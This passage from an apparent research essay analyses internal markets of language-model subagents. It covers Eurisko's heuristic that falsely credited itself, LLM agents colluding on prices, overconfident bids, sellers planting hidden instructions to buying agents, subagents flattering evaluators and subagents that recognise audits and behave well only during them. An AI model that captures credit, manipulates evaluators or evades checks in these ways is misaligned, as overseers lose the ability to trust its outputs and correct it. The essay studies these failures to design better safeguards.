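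Better measurement is another remedy. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a rule can share out everything and still give the right incentives, in almost all cases, if there are more separate measures of output than the total number of choices the workers make divided by n − 1, where n is the number of workers. Four workers with one choice each need more than 4/3, so two measures are enough. Different kinds of slacking affect the measures differently, so the rule can give the fines to someone who could not have been at fault. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found that when workers dislike risk, a contract that punishes all but one of them after a bad result can sometimes also work.

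An internal market that conserves money faces the same problem as Holmstrom's team. Trades only move credit around, so the subagents' total profits cannot exceed the outside reward. But when several subagents are essential, their contributions can add up to more than that reward. The owner can then conserve money and underpay them, or pay them in full by creating credit, which subagents in the Hayek machine learned to exploit.

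Selling the whole job from one subagent to the next avoids part of the conflict. A subagent that has bought an unfinished report at a fixed price keeps everything its work adds to the resale price. If its effort adds 3, it earns 3 instead of 0.75. This works only if the next buyer can see the improvement. Suppose verifying sources costs the search subagent 1 and adds 3 to the value of the final report, but verified and unverified sources look the same. The buyer pays the same price for both, so the search subagent skips verification.

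An auction does not solve this problem either. Holmstrom argued that competition between workers is useful only for the information it reveals. For example, if two writers both fail on the same report, the owner learns that the report was probably hard, which it could not have learned from one writer.

### Claiming credit: Eurisko

A subagent can gain income without adding value by claiming others' work, joining in when the reward is paid, using market power, colluding, making misleading bids, or pleasing the evaluator that pays the outside reward. The evidence for these methods varies, and much of it comes from markets where each trader works for a different owner.

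The best-known case of claiming others' work comes from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Eurisko searched for new ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could also invent new heuristics. Each heuristic had a score called its worth, which depended partly on the value of the discoveries it had helped make and affected how much the program used it.

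One heuristic that Eurisko invented soon rose to almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it was listing itself as a creator of valuable discoveries to which it had contributed nothing. The heuristics could change the program's code, including any simple safeguard against this, so Lenat had to prevent them from modifying part of the code.

"Comparative Ecology", by Miller and Drexler, discusses Eurisko and compares ways of evolving software systems that, according to Agoric's summary, would have "greater competence than those we can directly design". In a biological ecosystem, an organism has only what it can defend. Predators and parasites take resources and give nothing back, and their victims use some of their own resources for thorns, poisons and immune systems. In a market with secure property, a participant has to offer something that another accepts in order to gain resources.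 Miller and Drexler concluded that markets encourage cooperation more strongly than biological ecosystems do, and are therefore a better model for software.

Secure ownership would have stopped Lenat's heuristic. In the Hayek machine, a subagent cannot add itself to a sale afterward, because the buyer pays only the subagent that owned the world. This protects the record of who did what but does not ensure that the work was worth doing.

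A subagent can gain resources without a false record by joining in when the reward is paid, as Holland's parasitic rule showed. The case for this route rests mainly on reasoning about payment rules. Moghaddasi's payment for treating cells near the fire has a similar flaw, because two crews that treat the same cell both get paid. This payment produced worse results than the difference payoff, but the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from duplicated work.

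### Price wars, monopolies and cartels

Market power is easier to observe. Evidence now comes from language models that set prices, as well as from the failures under monopsony in auction chains. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which five firms, all run by one language model, sold the same product for 365 days. Each unit cost a firm 1 dollar, and each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of money left the market for good.

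| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price ÷ unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

With Gemini, the firms undercut one another until they were selling at a loss. Most failed, and the survivor then raised its price to more than three times its cost. The pattern was similar with GPT 5.4. Each figure covers only three runs, or 15 firms, but the differences between models are large.

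The result matters for any scheme that deletes bankrupt subagents, because a price war does not necessarily remove the worst firms. The winner becomes rich because its rivals have gone, so an owner who then copies the richest subagent rewards it for outlasting the others.

Karten and colleagues told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When all five Gemini firms had this instruction, bankruptcies fell to 7 per cent. But when each customer compared all five firms, more than 65 per cent of firms failed even with the instruction, whichever model ran them. Training worked better than instructions in a separate test with a small model. As the trained firms learned to hold their prices, the survival rate of their untrained competitors rose from 0 to 68 per cent.

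Pricing agents can also make the opposite mistake and keep prices too high. Suppose two sellers with a unit cost of 1 share ten customers a day. At a price of 3, each sells five units and earns 10 a day. If one cuts its price to 2.90, it wins all ten customers and earns 19 that day, but the other matches the cut the next day and the price soon falls to cost. Over ten days, a seller earns 100 by holding the price and little more than 19 by cutting it. Sellers that remember past prices can therefore settle on a high price without ever discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

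Karten and colleagues cite research in which simple learning programs colluded on prices without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly to avoid starting a price war. Small changes in the wording of their prompts substantially changed how high prices went, and the results extended to auctions. Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing vending machines, also produced what Karten and colleagues describe as de facto price cartels.

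The evidence on collusion is stronger for markets with several owners than for internal markets, where the published work on cartels is mostly theoretical. It is also hard to predict which failure will occur. Similar models ruin one another in one market and keep prices high in another, depending on the setup and the wording of the prompt.

### Bids from models that misjudge themselves

An honest bid can still mislead if the bidder misjudges itself. *MarketBench* tested this with six language models on 93 programming tasks. Each task was a real bug report from an open-source project, with tests that show whether a fix works. Before trying a task, each model estimated its chance of success and the number of tokens it would use.

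| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Tokens expected | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
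| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models succeeded about equally often, but their confidence varied widely. All six used more tokens than they predicted, and Gemini used about 31 times as many as it predicted.

*MarketBench* then turned these estimates into bids. A model asked for the payment at which it would expect to break even, given its token costs and a penalty of 2 dollars for failure:

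bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

where p is its stated chance of success. It won the task if its bid was below a reserve price drawn at random between 0 and 1 dollar. Leaving out the token cost, a model that states 92.9 per cent bids about 0.15 dollars and wins most of the time. A model that states 63.2 per cent bids about 1.16 dollars, which is above any possible reserve price. GPT-5.2 won a few auctions only because it was more confident about some tasks than others. An accurate estimate of 80.6 per cent would have led to a bid of about 0.48 dollars and a win roughly half the time.

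Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but Gemini earned 0.303 dollars per task and GPT-5.2 earned 0.006. With rent of 1 cent a task, GPT-5.2 would go bankrupt and Gemini would have offspring. Wealth in this market mostly measures confidence. In *Market-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, wealth may reflect a different skill, which is also distinct from doing a task well. Twenty language models traded eight kinds of goods over six rounds, and a few steadily increased their capital while most struggled to break even. Success depended on managing stock and finding a place in the market.

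*MarketBench* also ran a working market with the same six models on 50 tasks. It resembled an internal market because a single operator ran it, paid the models' costs directly and assigned the work using a score based on their bids. If a model failed a task, only a different model could make the second and last attempt.

The market solved 29 of the 50 tasks in its first run and 23 in a second run. GPT-5.2 working alone solved 24, and a central language model that assigned the same workers solved 27. The gap between the two market runs is as large as any difference between the methods, so the test cannot show which method is best. In the weaker run, Gemini won more of the work by bidding aggressively and displaced models better suited to it, which illustrates the danger of overconfidence.

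Giving each model a short note about its own record made its forecasts more accurate. The average forecast chance of success rose from 72.7 to 80.6 per cent, close to the actual rate of 79.0. A market where bidders had a similar note solved 28 tasks. But in the simulated auctions, the average profit hardly changed, from 0.085 to 0.082 dollars per task. The note described how good a model was on average, while an auction depends on information about which tasks it is good at.

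Subagents in Qi and colleagues' economy do not choose their own bids, so overconfidence cannot raise a bid. But a bid also gives no information about the subagent until others have survived or gone bankrupt at that price.

### Persuading the buyer and the evaluator

A subagent can also raise its income by influencing whoever decides its payment. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where assistant agents bought meals or building services for customers from agents that represented businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gained only if an order included everything they had asked for.

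Some businesses added manipulative text to their descriptions, such as invented awards, false reviews, scare stories about competitors, or hidden instructions to the buying agent. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and the hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The test shows that a seller can win payments just by changing its description, though the models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may resist better.

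Buyers also favoured whoever answered first. When three identical businesses made offers, the first won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and the third almost never did, an advantage of 10 to 30 times. A business in such a market gains more from replying quickly than from improving its service. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

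*Agent Bazaar* tested deception by a seller with several identities. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and one dishonest agent controlled 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers. It described poor cars as good ones, using a different writing style for each identity. When an identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the agent dropped it and started a new one with a reputation of 0.8.

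With three false identities, the deceiver took less than 5 per cent of the sellers' revenue. With nine, it made up three-quarters of the sellers but took only 10 to 17 per cent, depending on which model was buying, so the buyers avoided most of the bad cars. But they also bought less from everyone, and the number of bids fell from about ten a round to six. The false sellers' reputations dropped to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers' stayed almost perfect, but the buyers did not consistently use this difference. When the deceiver had six identities, instructing buyers to compare price, description and reputation cut its share of revenue by about 30 per cent.

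In an internal market, subagents have the most to gain from persuading the evaluator that pays the outside reward. If that evaluator is a language model that reads the finished report, a subagent may be able to earn more by changing the wording than by correcting the content. The Hayek machine's gains in coloured squares on the Rubik's cube were a simple form of this.

Difference payoffs do not detect this kind of capture if the owner calculates them from the evaluator's scores. Suppose a subagent adds confident phrases that raise the score from 80 to 90 but make the report no more accurate. A replay without the subagent gives 80, so its difference payoff is 10. The owner would need a separate accuracy check to find that its real contribution was 0.

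### What carries over to one owner

Wolpert and Tumer pointed out that someone who designs all the agents controls their entire "psychology" and does not need auctions to make them honest. This is true of simple learning programs whose only aim is the payoff the designer sets. Language models come with habits from their training, including overconfidence and a preference for the first offer. An owner can change the prompt and sometimes train the model further, but cannot assume it will behave like a program that started with no habits.

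Failures caused by agents' mistakes carry over to internal markets, because an overconfident subagent displaces a better one even when both have the same owner. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' errors rather than conflicting interests, and the same goes for the misjudged bids in *MarketBench*.

Deception for private gain should be rarer at first, because subagents with one owner have no outside principal to enrich. It becomes more likely once the owner chooses which subagents to keep and copy based on their wealth. The owner controls the subagents' identities, so a subagent cannot open new accounts as the used-car seller did. But replacing a bankrupt subagent with a revised copy and fresh credit has a similar effect, unless the owner keeps a record of the whole lineage.

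Collusion carries over from one auction to the next if subagents remember earlier ones and expect to meet again. An owner can try to prevent this by clearing their memories or changing the order in which they meet, but clearing memories may also remove lessons they need for their work.

Well-designed rules can help. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied mechanisms that pair participants by their ranked preferences, without prices. The theory's main predictions held, and the mechanisms worked closer to their design with language models than with people. According to the paper, however, these agents' strategies vary with the wording of the rules and the amount of reasoning they can do, so the rules may need stricter guarantees that honesty is an agent's best strategy. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) distinguishes markets, which aim at efficient allocation, from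 the case of a single owner with a long-lived agent, where the owner must also limit the gaming of metrics and incentives for self-preservation.

A single owner has two advantages over a market regulator. It can use each subagent's measured success rate instead of the subagent's own estimate, and it can collect all the offers before showing them to a buyer in random order, which removes the reward for speed.

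The owner can also compare income with contribution on a sample of jobs. Suppose the research assistant does 10,000 jobs a month. Replaying 100 of them without each of the ten richest subagents takes 1,000 extra runs, or about 10 per cent more computing. A subagent that earns 20 credits a job and contributes 2 would probably stand out, but random variation could hide a gap of 1 or 2 credits. The check will also miss capture by poorer subagents, and by pairs that cover for each other when the owner removes only one.

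## Would a long-lived system with an internal market keep its goal?

Replaying a sample of jobs can expose capture at the time of the check. A system that runs for years is harder to supervise, because its subagents keep earning credit, going bankrupt and producing copies between checks. The system drifts if its work moves away from the owner's goal without anyone deciding to change it.

The argument that drift is likely has five premises:

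1. A subagent's influence or survival depends on its credit.
2. Credit departs from contribution somewhere in the system.
3. New subagents appear in enough variety, over enough time, to find the gap.
4. Gains compound, because wealth buys more computing, more copies and perhaps influence over the rules.
5. Nothing outside the market corrects the problem in time.

Different researchers have argued for different steps. The Hayek machine and *Economy of Minds* satisfy the first step by design, because wealth decides which subagents stay. Grefenstette's losing rule and Holmstrom's theorem about shared output support the second. On the third, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software can adapt much faster than living things, because developers can rewrite and recombine its parts almost at will. The paper uses "selection pressure" for the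 forces that determine which traits spread and which disappear. Tomašev and colleagues support parts of the last two steps. They expect that agents with more computing power and better information will gain an advantage, and that agents will often act too fast for people to supervise them in real time.

Hammond et al. and Tomašev et al. write mainly about agents with different owners. Their points apply to an internal market only if its owner lets subagents compete for survival or resources.

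If the owner makes any one premise false, this argument no longer applies, though the system could still drift for another reason. Each remedy has a drawback, usually that the system becomes less able to adapt.

### Judging subagents by accuracy instead of income

Some internal markets do not meet the first premise. In Spawn, for example, the market never copied or deleted anything, so a subagent that captured credit could win more processor time but could not multiply.

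An owner who wants selection can base it on something other than income. XCS, for example, selects rules by how accurately they predict their payoff. A language-model economy could similarly ask each subagent to forecast what it will earn on a job, then copy the subagents whose forecasts are most accurate.

This would penalise some useful subagents. The checker finds a mistake one time in five and earns 60 credits when it does. It averages 12 credits a job, but its income on a single job typically differs from that by 24. A drafter that always earns 12 would look far more accurate. The owner could judge the checker on its average over 50 jobs, which would cut the typical error to about 3.4 credits. But judging any newcomer would then take 50 jobs, so the system would adapt more slowly.

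A subagent that has learned which phrases please the evaluator would pass this test, as Holland's harder parasite would, because it can forecast its income perfectly.

### A gap that conserved money does not close

Baum answered the second premise by making ownership clear and conserving money in trades between agents, so that newcomers can profit only by raising the reward the system earns from outside.

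The remaining question is what the outside reward pays for. Suppose the research assistant earns 60 credits for each report in which the evaluator finds no error, and the market charges subagents for computing. A careful drafter spends 2 credits verifying its sources. A careless one skips this step, and as a result one in ten of its reports contains an error. The evaluator catches only one in six of these errors.

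| Drafter | Average reward | Cost of verifying | Value of the job | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 2 | 58 | 0% |
| Careless | 59 | 0 | 59 | 10% |

The careless drafter can bid 58.50, win every auction and still make a profit. Its trades meet all of Baum's conditions. The outside reward falls by less than 2 per cent, while the share of wrong reports rises from zero to 10 per cent. The careful drafter cannot win the work back, because it would lose money on any bid above 58. It would win only if the evaluator caught more than a third of the errors.

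Competition does not help here. If several careless drafters bid the price up to 59, the search subagent receives more for its sources. The whole chain earns more than it would with a careful drafter, because it no longer pays for verification.

Conserving money does not stop a sole buyer from underpaying its suppliers either. Even second-price auctions can go wrong over time. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Paes Leme and others showing that automatic bidders that keep adjusting to one another may never settle on bidding their true values.

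Strict conservation also makes a system less flexible, because new subagents need starting capital from a rich parent. If the research assistant's clients switch from English contracts to Portuguese ones, the English specialists will be the ones with money to invest.

### How long it takes to find a gap

Evolution requires copying, variation and selection. In the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen argues that companies vary and face selection but cannot copy themselves, since a new division may have none of its parent's strengths. Branwen thinks this is why the most efficient companies have not filled the economy with their descendants. A prompt is easy to copy exactly, so an internal market whose agents are prompts can evolve in a way that a human economy mostly cannot, either towards good work or towards capture.

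Suppose a program creates ten newcomers a day, and one in 1,000 has a prompt that exploits a gap. The chance that at least one such newcomer has appeared is

1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>

after n newcomers. That is 63 per cent after 100 days and 97 per cent after a year.

Most of these newcomers will still fail through bad luck. Suppose each ordinary subagent leaves one copy per round on average, counting itself if it survives, and the exploiting type leaves 1.01. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for random counts, a single exploiter founds a lasting line only about one time in fifty. The system would need about 50,000 newcomers, or nearly 14 years, to produce one that does. The danger is much greater when the exploiter's advantage is larger. If it leaves 1.2 copies, its chance rises to 31 per cent, and the wait falls to about ten months.

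The estimate also assumes that new prompts are random. In Qi and colleagues' economy, a language model rewrites the prompts of failed subagents. If a subagent failed by losing credit, the model may write a new prompt that directly exploits the gap. If one newcomer in 50 exploited it, instead of one in 1,000, the ten months would shrink to about 16 days.

Copying can also change a prompt without any selection. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 articles in different styles and answer the same ten questions about each article. Accuracy fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the changes of style probably caused a larger drop than careful editing would. But the result is still a reason for an owner to compare prompts that are eight generations old with the originals.

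The simplest remedy is to freeze the population before use, as Qi and colleagues did for testing, so that newcomers appear only during training. But freezing helps much less if training for each release starts from the previous release's population. Seven releases with 100 rounds of training each then add up to 700 rounds of selection. The owner can avoid this by starting each time from an approved original, but the system then loses everything it has learned since.

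### How a small advantage grows

Suppose a type of subagent that exploits a gap holds 0.1 per cent of all wealth, and its wealth grows 1 per cent faster per round than everyone else's. Its odds, meaning its share divided by the share of all the others, start at 1 to 999 and multiply by 1.01 each round. The type holds half the wealth when the odds reach 1, which takes

ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694 rounds

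| Round | Share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.7% |
| 400 | 5.1% |
| 600 | 28% |
| 694 | 50% |
| 800 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

The share stays below 1 per cent for more than 200 rounds, so an owner who looks only at the largest subagents would miss the early growth. The 694 rounds take about two days if the research assistant does 10,000 jobs a month and wealth compounds after each one, but 58 years if wealth compounds once a month.

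The calculation assumes that each type's earnings are proportional to its wealth. This was roughly true in Qian's betting market, where winners shared the pool in proportion to their bets. If a subagent's savings do not help it earn more, an advantage of 1 per cent does not compound. One subagent that earns 101 credits a round among 999 that each earn 100 will hold about 0.101 per cent of all the earnings, however long the market runs. In the Hayek machine and *Economy of Minds*, compounding comes mostly through copying.

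The other assumption is that the advantage stays constant. A subagent that lives off the other subagents, like Holland's parasite, has less income to take as its kind multiplies and its victims go bankrupt. A subagent that exploits the evaluator isn't limited this way, because the evaluator pays the same for each misleading report until someone changes the reward.

An auction can also make the takeover much faster. The careless drafter has an advantage of only about 2 per cent over the careful one, but because the highest bidder always wins, the careless drafter gets all the work as soon as it enters.

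Wealth would be more dangerous if it also gave subagents influence over the rules. Suppose they vote on the rent in proportion to their wealth. A specialist that makes 20 credits once every 15 jobs survives at a rent of 1 credit a job and goes bankrupt at 2. Rich subagents could remove it by voting for the higher rent, without doing better work. Baum and Durdanovic set their tax rate and other constants by hand, though they noted that the system could in principle learn them. Preventing subagents from changing these settings is a simple precaution, but the owner then has to adjust them when the work changes.

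### Taxes, resets and limits on market share

A flat percentage tax on wealth does not by itself stop the exploiting type from growing its share. If every subagent loses 2 per cent of its balance, the tax does not change the exploiting type's odds, which keep multiplying by 1.01.

The tax works if the owner returns the money in equal amounts to every subagent. Suppose the exploiting type is one subagent among 1,000 and cannot copy itself. With a tax of 2 per cent a round, its share settles at about 0.2 per cent of all wealth. With a tax of 0.5 per cent, its share still grows to about half, because the tax takes less than the type gains. If the type can copy itself, each copy collects an equal payment, so the owner also has to limit copying.

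The tax holds back good subagents in the same way. A drafter whose work really is 1 per cent better would also stay at about 0.2 per cent. Unless the owner has another way to tell capture from merit, it cannot slow the growth of capture without slowing the growth of merit too.

Resetting budgets limits the exploiting type's growth but has the same drawback. If all balances return to their starting levels every 100 rounds, the exploiting type can grow only from 0.1 to 0.27 per cent before the next reset. Each reset also erases the record of which subagents have done well, and it removes the reserves that carry subagents with irregular income through bad luck. Resetting the balances while keeping the copies leaves much of the exploiting type's growth in place.

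A limit on market share prevents any one lineage from taking over. Suppose the best writer's work is worth 0.80 credits a job, the next best writer's is worth 0.70, and no lineage may do more than 60 per cent of the jobs. The other 40 per cent go to the weaker writer, which costs the owner an average of 0.04 credits a job, or 5 per cent of the value of the best writer's work. The owner also has to track ancestry, since a lineage could otherwise split into several that each stay under the limit. Even then, the limit would not stop a cartel of unrelated lineages.

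The owner can also restrict what subagents can buy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight when agents exchange it for ordinary money. If credit in an internal market pays only for turns and processor time, subagents cannot use it to buy influence outside the system. This makes the system somewhat less flexible, because a subagent that unexpectedly needs to buy a dataset has to ask a person.

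### A slow test of the whole system

All these safeguards work inside the market. Branwen's essay describes a different kind of protection, in which a fast process does most of the learning and a slow one tests the results. Managers run a company by internal measures, such as its number of daily users, but if those measures are misleading enough, the company eventually goes bankrupt.

Branwen gives the example of a DeepMind system that learned to play a team game based on the shooting game Quake. Each of its 30 agents learned quickly from the points it earned during matches. But an agent can score many points and still lose, for instance by ignoring its teammates. A second process therefore judged agents by whether they won, which was a slower signal but the actual goal. It replaced weak agents with altered copies of better ones, and adjusted how much each kind of point was worth to an agent.

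The owner of an internal market could do the same by running ten separate economies on similar work. Every three months, experts would check a sample of finished reports from each, and the owner would replace the worst economy with a copy of the best. An economy full of careless drafters would lose to one with careful drafters, even though careless drafters win inside each economy.

The test takes a lot of work. Suppose one economy gets 90 per cent of its reports right and another gets 88 per cent. Experts would have to check about 2,000 reports from each for the difference to be twice its typical error. At half an hour each, the 4,000 reports would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's time. The result would also give very little information about why one economy did better. Branwen compares this to running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which gives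 one bit of information about billions of decisions.

If exploiters can take over an economy in two days, all ten economies may have the same fault by the time of a quarterly test. Comparing them with one another would then not reveal it, so the owner needs to compare them with a fixed standard or an archived version that passed an earlier test.

Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses, and a return to earlier strategies when a system's behaviour crosses set limits. Their example is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about 1 trillion dollars in 15 minutes and a halt in trading followed. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. A pause gives people time to investigate. Returning to an archived version removes a fault without anyone having to explain it, but also removes every useful change made since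 that version.

The subagents must not be able to change the test. Branwen retells the story of researchers who built gloves and socks to warn patients who could not feel pain, many of them with leprosy or diabetes. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. The researchers then added electric shocks, but some patients switched the device off while they did something dangerous, then switched it back on. If subagents can choose which reports the experts see, or delay a check, they could evade the test in the same way.

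The experts also need a better measure of the goal than the evaluator uses. If they judge reports by the same criteria and miss the same errors, the slow test will favour the same careless drafters.

### The case for keeping the market

Defenders of internal markets can reply that any learning system has much of this problem. If an owner trained an orchestrator on the same evaluator's scores and charged it for computing, the orchestrator could also learn that verifying sources costs more than it earns. A market with a poor reward should be compared with other systems that learn from the same reward, and it has several advantages over them.

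A market records who paid whom. In the accelerator-design task, Qi and colleagues could follow each subagent's wealth as it rose after a record-breaking design and fell with rent. On one problem, two descendants of a subagent that summarised earlier trials lost their money and disappeared, while on another a planner's lineage produced two successful offspring. In the research assistant, the owner could see in the accounts, the same day, that the careless drafter had gone from no jobs to all of them. The accounts would not show that its reports are worse, but they would show the owner which subagent to inspect. If a single neural network learned the same shortcut, there would be no comparable record. An owner can also remove one lineage without retraining the rest.

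A market also has no single planner that can fail. If a change to an orchestrator's prompt makes it stop requesting checks, every job is affected at once. In a market, a bad change to one subagent affects only the auctions it wins, and other subagents can still outbid it. This protection is weaker when every subagent uses the same language model. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model share its weaknesses, so all of them may fail on the same job.

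A market removes parts that earn less than they spend, even when nobody has noticed they are useless. Qi and colleagues tested this on Cloudcast, a task in which agents improve a program to make large data transfers cheaper. Their economy reached an average cost of 673 over three attempts, compared with 930 for a program that evolves code without a market. The best result from repeated runs of several agents without selection was 999. Three attempts are few, but the comparison suggests that having several agents does not explain the whole gain.

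These advantages are strongest when the owner uses the records. A fixed workflow written by a programmer involves no selection, so this argument for drift does not apply to it. An owner whose work rarely changes may be better off without a market. The case for a market is much stronger where the work changes too often for anyone to keep rewriting the workflow.

### What longer experiments have found

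The Hayek machine provides the best evidence that an internal market can keep its goal for a long time. In some of Baum and Durdanovic's runs, subagents kept cooperating in long chains over millions of puzzles. But the machine paid only for correct copies, which were exactly what the owner wanted, so subagents had no mismatch between the reward and the goal to exploit. They did exploit the bugs that created money. Together, these results suggest that drift depends more on how far the reward differs from the owner's goal than on the length of the run.

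Newer experiments with language models are much too short for a 1 per cent advantage to matter, but Qi and colleagues found that a population's history affects its later performance. Their economy finished at about 57 per cent when it learned from easy mathematics problems first, and at about 47 per cent when it started with the hard ones. A long-lived system may likewise keep traces of its early work.

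Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) that measured how cooperation changed over generations. Groups of agents repeatedly played a game in which each could do better by not cooperating, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude groups kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60 per cent. The same selection rule can therefore have different effects on different models, so an owner cannot assume that a market that is stable with one model will be stable with the next.

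That experiment shows that selection can change how language models treat one another, but this is only part of the argument for drift, because the agents had no owner with a goal of its own and no evaluator to deceive. Hammond and colleagues also note that most research on unstable behaviour among learning agents has used small, abstract games and simple programs. The Hayek machine ran for long enough but had simple subagents and a nearly perfect reward, while the language-model economies had capable subagents and imperfect rewards but ran only briefly. Neither shows how quickly a capable population would find a flaw to exploit in a real evaluator.

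### A system that designs its own market

An advanced AI system that designed a market for its own subagents could foresee capture, simulate thousands of rounds before using a design, and reject any design in which subagents profited without contributing. It might also see no need for a market. Branwen notes that large technology companies already solve planning problems with millions of variables, and that internally they look little like competitive markets.

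If the system does use a market, it could fill the market with copies of itself that share its goal, which would remove the conflict of interest at the start. But if the market then copies and rewrites subagents according to their income, later generations will have different prompts, and selection will favour the ones that earn the most.

The subagents might also be as capable as the designer. Hammond and colleagues describe how competing agents keep finding one another's weaknesses and fixing their own, which pushes them all towards more sophisticated strategies. In one study, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use objects as tools. Subagents competing for credit could likewise learn to recognise the designer's checks.

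Suppose a subagent can capture 14 credits on each job and has 200 credits to lose. If the designer checks 1 per cent of jobs and takes everything from a subagent it catches, the average loss is 2 credits a job, so capture is still profitable. The designer has to check at least 7 per cent of jobs to make capture unprofitable, if we ignore what the subagent would have earned later. If the subagent can recognise half the checks and behave well during them, the minimum rises to 14 per cent. A larger fine wouldn't help, because the subagent has only 200 credits.

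The outside reward may also match the designer's goal poorly. If the market pays for customer ratings but the designer wants accurate reports, the market needs a way to judge accuracy apart from the ratings.

The designer also has to keep that judgement separate from the market. If the designer is one of the subagents, or pays for its computing from the market's income, a version that tolerates profitable flattery will have more to spend than one that forbids it. The designer can avoid this by paying for itself and its tests from a fixed budget that no subagent's earnings can change.
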